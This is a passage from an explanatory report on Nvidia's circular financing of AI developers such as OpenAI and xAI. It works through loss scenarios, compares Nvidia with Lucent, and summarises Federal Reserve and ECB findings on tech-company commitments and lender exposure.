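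Purchases through intermediaries are the hardest to trace. In January 2026 the investment firm Valor Equity Partners raised $5.4 billion, including $1.9 billion from Nvidia, through a new company to buy Nvidia chips and related equipment for Elon Musk's xAI. Burry called the deal "fugazi", meaning fake, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Michael Burry Just Called Nvidia's SpaceX Chip Deal 'Fugazi.'* (2026). A commentator quoted in Futuriom's *Michael Burry Says NVIDIA Is Putting your Pension At Risk* (2026) argues that Nvidia should either subtract the $1.9 billion from the sale or check whether it has enough control over the new company, or bears enough of the risk, to include the company in its own accounts. If Nvidia did include it, the whole sale would disappear from Nvidia's revenue, because a company can't earn revenue by selling to itself.

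The xAI deal is too small to have distorted Nvidia's revenue much, as $1.9 billion is about 2% of the company's total for the quarter to July. But Anthony Scilipoti of Veritas Investment Research told Quartz that his team had found another 80 to 100 circular deals involving Nvidia. Without their sizes, it is hard to tell how much they could have distorted the total.

Tunguz's $581 billion figure for all of Nvidia's commitments is far too broad a measure of support for customers, because it includes Nvidia's promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity from its suppliers.

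Kress gave a more useful number on the August call, when she said she expected the AI developers that Nvidia supports with its balance sheet to account for roughly a quarter of its business next year. She also expected total revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal year 2028, which runs from early 2027 to early 2028. If Nvidia's revenue this quarter only matches last quarter's, it will total about $410 billion this fiscal year and about $700 billion the next. A quarter of that is around $175 billion, almost six times the $30 billion investment.

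Some of that $175 billion doesn't depend on Nvidia's help. Kress said, for example, that one developer had secured a lot of Nvidia capacity on its own and would get credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts more. The estimate may also omit some sales that Nvidia supports. Kress said the rest of the chips would go to customers that have investment-grade credit or are backed by a company that has it. Nvidia has investment-grade credit, so it isn't clear whether she included neoclouds that rely on Nvidia's promise to rent their unsold capacity in that group.

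### Does support create sales when chips are scarce?

If Nvidia helps OpenAI buy chips that another customer would have bought at the same price, its total sales don't change. The support affects only who gets the chips. Nvidia says it is in roughly this position. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double in fiscal 2028, but that a supply shortage would hold growth to about 70%.

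This argument can be tested with Nvidia's numbers. In the table, this fiscal year's revenue is set at 100, and the supported developers are assumed to account for a quarter of both orders and deliveries.

| Fiscal 2028 | Orders | Deliveries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI developers that Nvidia supports | 50 | 42.5 |
| All other customers | 150 | 127.5 |
| Total | 200 | 170 |

If the supported developers could buy nothing without Nvidia's help, the other customers would take 150 and Nvidia's sales would be about 12% lower. But if those developers could buy 20 on their own, or 40% of what they wanted, Nvidia would still sell everything it could make. It seems quite likely that they could, since they have revenue and other investors. So for the coming year, the shortage is a strong argument against the claim that Nvidia's support creates its sales.

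But the reply depends on customers' forecasts, and buyers who fear a shortage often ask for more than they need. Some of the other customers may also be counting on business from the supported developers. Even in a real shortage, extra buyers make it easier for Nvidia to raise prices, as it plans to do early in the next fiscal year.

Nvidia expects supply to be a bottleneck until at least January 2028, the end of its fiscal 2028, but the first stage of the Ohio campus is due after that. Nobody knows whether chips will still be scarce when OpenAI starts to fill those buildings, so today's shortage is not proof that Nvidia would have sold the same chips to someone else.

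Support can also increase Nvidia's sales without increasing total demand for computing. OpenAI is designing its own chips and has agreed to buy AMD's, but the Ohio site has to use Nvidia's. Some of Nvidia's sales there may be ones that a competitor would otherwise have made.

### Who is paying for AI in the end?

Nvidia's largest group of customers is the hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They accounted for $49 billion, or 55%, of its $89 billion in data center revenue in the quarter to July 2026. These companies have large, profitable businesses and don't need Nvidia's money to buy its chips. UBS expected the four biggest technology companies to have $203 billion in cash left in 2025 after their capital spending. But their budgets have grown a great deal since then. Kress put capital spending by the top five hyperscalers at nearly $800 billion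 for 2026 and $1.3 trillion for 2027, so it is less certain that they can keep paying for it all from their own cash flow.

Nvidia's data center sales to neoclouds, businesses, national AI projects and other customers rose 25% from the previous quarter, compared with 13% for the hyperscalers. These customers accounted for about $8 billion of the roughly $14 billion increase. Kress presented this as a sign that Nvidia has a broader range of customers. Tunguz agrees but points out that many of the newer customers have weaker finances, so Nvidia will probably have to provide more financing to keep them growing.

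The split doesn't separate end users from companies involved in the circular deals. A hyperscaler may pay cash for chips and then rent them to an AI developer that depends on investors, including Nvidia. Anthropic, for example, uses Microsoft's cloud and Nvidia's chips, and both companies invest in it. Some of the neoclouds' capacity also goes to hyperscalers. Kress cited the cloud industry's backlog of more than $2 trillion as evidence of demand, but a backlog can consist largely of AI developers' promises, as Oracle's seems to.

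The foreword to the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) also states that "circular financing is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Intrinsic demand is what customers would buy without the financing. The foreword does not claim that demand is fake.

OpenAI's revenue is better evidence of demand, because most of it comes from people and businesses that pay to use its models. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That is about five times its mid-2025 level. Although OpenAI can use Nvidia's investment to buy more computing, the investment can't make millions of people pay for ChatGPT. Burry's claim of "nowhere near enough demand" looks much weaker than it did when he made it.

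But OpenAI's commitments are still well above its revenue. Its contract with Oracle alone averages $60 billion a year. Nvidia estimates that roughly $600 billion of its equipment will go to OpenAI through 2030, which averages about $135 billion a year, although OpenAI or its cloud companies could spread that cost over the life of the chips. Meeting these commitments would take rapid revenue growth, but the Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had barely changed in two months.

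OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web. Its revenue covered a little under half of its costs on that measure. At the same rate of loss, Nvidia's $30 billion would cover OpenAI's losses for about eight months.

Most of the money that fills such gaps comes from other investors. Kress said that venture capital funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026, and that AI companies spend roughly 70% of such funding on computing. That would be about $280 billion from half a year of fundraising, far more than the nearly $50 billion Nvidia had invested in leading AI developers by August. This weakens Chanos's version of the charge, since Nvidia supplies a fairly small part of the money that keeps unprofitable AI companies buying chips. It fits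 Burry's comparison with Cisco better, because investors who expect future demand can pay for too many chips without help from the chipmaker.

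## Who bears the loss if demand falls short?

The second objection to circular financing is that if investors and lenders have paid for more computing than customers want, a few companies would take the loss several times over, because they are each other's customers, shareholders and guarantors. This objection holds even if all of today's demand is real, since the companies have signed contracts that assume much more demand in 2030 and beyond.

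If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose its orders, as any supplier would, but it would also lose money on its OpenAI shares and might have to pay under the Ohio guarantees. Its investments in CoreWeave and in SB Energy, OpenAI's landlord in Ohio, would probably fall in value too. SoftBank is in a similar position because it is the main owner of SB Energy and a large shareholder in OpenAI.

### If OpenAI can't pay for what it ordered

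Suppose OpenAI becomes insolvent in 2029 and gives up half of the capacity it rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. It also stops paying for three of the nine stages of the Ohio campus, the only ones open by then. The owners' losses depend mainly on whether anyone else wants the capacity. If a fraction *u* of it finds new customers, who pay a fraction *p* of the old rent, the owner loses

R(1 − up)

a year, where R is the rent OpenAI used to pay for it.

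The table shows two versions of this invented case. In the first, rivals have taken OpenAI's customers and rent all of the capacity at 90% of the old price. In the second, demand for AI has fallen short everywhere, so new customers rent only half of the capacity, at half the old price. The calculation spreads the Oracle and CoreWeave contracts evenly over five years. For Ohio, it assumes that the guaranteed value is $35 billion, a third of Nvidia's $105 billion limit, and that the landlord recovers 90% of that value in the first version and 25% in the second.

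| | OpenAI loses to rivals | Demand falls short everywhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle's lost rent | $3 billion a year | $22.5 billion a year |
| CoreWeave's lost rent | $0.2 billion a year | $1.7 billion a year |
| Nvidia's payment for Ohio | $3.5 billion, once | $26 billion, once |
| Nvidia's loss on its OpenAI shares | up to $30 billion | up to $30 billion |

Oracle is in the most danger. Its yearly loss in the second version is larger than its revenue from all customers between June and August 2026, and it would still owe interest on its debts and rent to its landlords. Many of those landlords have presumably borrowed against Oracle's promise to pay, so if Oracle fell behind, their lenders would lose money next.

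CoreWeave would lose much less, $1.7 billion, but that is about half of what it now pays in interest each year. Its lenders could seize the chips that secure their loans, though other lenders might be trying to sell the same kind of chip at the same time. Nvidia has promised to rent CoreWeave's unsold capacity, which would move some of the loss to Nvidia. Nvidia's agreements with other cloud companies have the same effect, so they cost Nvidia the most when demand is weak.

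Nvidia's Ohio payment also depends on timing. A failure in the early 2030s, when more stages are open, could cost Nvidia far more than one in 2029. If OpenAI gave up the whole guaranteed site when the guaranteed value was $105 billion, and 25% of that value were recovered, Nvidia would owe about $79 billion.

Lost sales would probably hurt Nvidia more than its Ohio guarantees. The AI developers that Nvidia supports may account for roughly $175 billion of its sales next year. Those sales would bring in about $131 billion of gross profit at the 74.8% gross margin Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026. That is more than the most it could owe under the guarantees.

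Nvidia also had $279 billion in supply and capacity commitments to its own suppliers in mid-2026, according to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If demand fell short, Nvidia could have to pay OpenAI's landlord and buy many parts it no longer needed in the same year.

### What happened to Lucent

Lucent, the telephone equipment maker that Chanos compares with Nvidia, is the usual example of vendor financing gone wrong. In the late 1990s many new telecom companies built networks with borrowed money, and Lucent lent some of them the money to buy its equipment. By autumn 2000 it had promised customers up to $8.1 billion in credit, about 24% of its yearly revenue.

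One of these customers was Winstar, which sold wireless phone and internet connections to offices. Lucent had agreed to lend it up to $2 billion. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more money. A bankruptcy court later ordered Lucent to return a loan repayment of about $188 million, plus interest. The judge found that Lucent had enough control over Winstar to make it order equipment it didn't need, which helped Lucent reach its sales targets.

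Lucent set aside roughly $2 billion for bad debts and customer financing in the fiscal year to September 2001. This added to its $16.2 billion loss that year, but most of the loss came from the collapse in orders, along with asset write-downs and the cost of job cuts. By fiscal 2002 its revenue had dropped from about $34 billion to about $12 billion, partly because it spun off its chip business.

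Relative to revenue, Nvidia's exposure is already larger than Lucent's was. Nvidia reported $118 billion in guarantees in November 2026, about 29% of the roughly $410 billion in revenue it is on course for this fiscal year. That figure excludes its shareholdings and its promises to rent computing capacity. Like Lucent's customers, Nvidia's weaker customers also depend on investors who could lose interest.

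Nvidia's guarantees are much smaller relative to its profits than Lucent's promised credit was. Lucent earned about $1.2 billion in fiscal 2000, so the credit it had promised equaled nearly seven years of profit. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter, and all of its guarantees together amount to less than six months of profit at that rate.

Lucent mostly lent money, while Nvidia has mostly bought shares and given guarantees. OpenAI doesn't have to repay the $30 billion from Nvidia's share purchase, so that money can't push it into default. But shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy, so Nvidia would probably recover less of its investment than a lender would.

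Nvidia's guarantees resemble Lucent's loans more than they appear to, because both lose the supplier money when the customer fails. Nvidia has a better fallback, though, because it can take over the Ohio lease and pass the site to another AI company, whereas Lucent's collateral was often a half-finished network. This only helps if another company wants the site, and AI chips lose value much faster than buildings or buried fiber.

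### How much can Nvidia absorb?

Nvidia's defenders can point out that its guarantees have limits and conditions, and that it had paid nothing under them by late October. The limits matter more than the lack of payments, because the Ohio site is still unbuilt. Nvidia spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks in the quarter to October. At that rate, stopping both for a year would save enough to pay the full $105 billion, so the guarantees by themselves seem unlikely to bankrupt it.

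But a limit on Nvidia's payments doesn't reduce the total loss, because SB Energy and its lenders would bear whatever the guarantee doesn't cover. Nvidia's financial strength doesn't help Oracle, which has no guarantee from Nvidia for its OpenAI contract and already spends more cash than it brings in. The reply is therefore convincing for Nvidia and for companies such as Microsoft and Google that have large profits from other businesses, but weaker for Oracle, CoreWeave and the developers who build data centers with borrowed money.

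### The $3 trillion of commitments

The US Federal Reserve examined these connections in its *Financial Stability Report* of November 13, 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that none of the previous five editions had a section on borrowing for data centers. The Fed counted more than $1 trillion in leases that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had signed but that had not yet started, and more than $2 trillion in the companies' other commitments. The other commitments included residual value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a buyer to pay for an agreed amount whether or not it uses it.

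For comparison, Fed Governor Michael Barr expected the same companies' ordinary debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The Fed warned that the figures are "not directly comparable", so they don't show that the companies' true debts are almost five times as large as they appear.

One reason is that the Fed added up future payments without discounting them. A company that will pay $1 billion a year in rent for 20 years has $20 billion of commitments by this count. At an interest rate of 6%, those payments are worth about $11.5 billion today. The total also includes guarantees that may never cost anything, and orders for goods and services that the companies can use or sell.

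Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the total from the seven companies' own filings and reached $3.18 trillion:

| Type of commitment, mid-2026 | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion |
| Guarantees and backstops for other companies, at their maximum | $0.115 trillion |

The $3 trillion is a poor measure of circular financing because most of it consists of profitable companies' own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies were about 4% of the total, or about 7% with the Ohio guarantee that Nvidia signed in August. Some of the rest may have little to do with AI. The largest item is $707 billion of contracts at Alphabet, Google's parent company, which cover content as well as supplies and energy.

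Losses could spread because data center developers borrow against technology companies' leases, and suppliers borrow against those companies' orders. Through such links, the Fed wrote, the largest technology companies "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn". According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the Fed also noted that makers of AI chips sometimes guarantee the resale value of the chips that secure their customers' loans. A chipmaker that does this would have to pay when used chips are cheap, which is also when it would struggle to sell new ones.

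A similar count by the European Central Bank a few days later found more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, the Fed's seven plus Anthropic. The two central banks used different methods, so the difference between their totals can't be used to work out what Anthropic owes. The ECB considers promises to pay for other companies' data centers and chips "debt-like in economic terms" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*).

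The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owns 80% of the joint venture behind Meta's $27 billion Hyperion data center in Louisiana. This ownership structure keeps the full debt off Meta's balance sheet, but Meta has promised to pay rent and has guaranteed part of the site's value. A lender to the project is therefore relying on Meta almost as much as if it had lent to Meta directly.

Under US accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability only once it can use the building or equipment. The ECB worries that the liabilities will keep appearing as new data centers open, even if AI earnings have disappointed by then. The companies' debts would rise relative to their profits, and their credit ratings would suffer.

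Lichtenberg compares this with Citigroup, which in December 2007 took $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet funds onto its own books. The funds depended on short-term loans that they had to keep renewing, so the trouble spread within months. Data center leases and bonds usually run for many years, which would give companies and lenders more time to adjust.

### The lenders at the end of the chain

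Until recently, the largest technology companies paid for most of the buildout from their own cash flow, an important difference from the telecom boom. As 樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告*, the Fed thinks strong cash flow reduced their need to borrow, at least until this year. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the amount for all of 2023. Such borrowing made up about 31% of the year's new investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies, compared with less than 6% in 2023.

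The riskier debt has different holders, which according to the Fed include life insurers, funds that buy the bonds of companies with weak credit, and business development companies, which lend to smaller firms. These lenders would take losses before the owners of the safest bonds did, and many of them invest money for ordinary savers. Some were already under strain. The Fed reports that shares in business development companies had fallen, and that funds were still limiting withdrawals, with more money leaving than coming in.

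The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities involved in financing advanced computing. This total combines loans with very different risks, such as a loan to Microsoft and a loan to a new data center developer, so it is not an estimate of what the banks would lose. The Fed judged the banking system to be sound and includes these exposures in its yearly stress tests.

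The ECB also does not consider euro area banks' direct exposure to a fall in AI assets to be large, but it warns that losses could reach them through their links with funds and other non-bank lenders. Barr worries that investors can't easily see these links. He said this opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because people who don't know which lenders are in trouble may pull their money from all of them.

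Market participants have also become more worried. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey in September and October, 87% of 23 contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% of 20 in the spring. The samples are small, and not all of the contacts were thinking of circular financing. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) lists their concerns as cyberattacks, complex AI financing, and the possibility that disappointing AI earnings could drag down the whole stock market.
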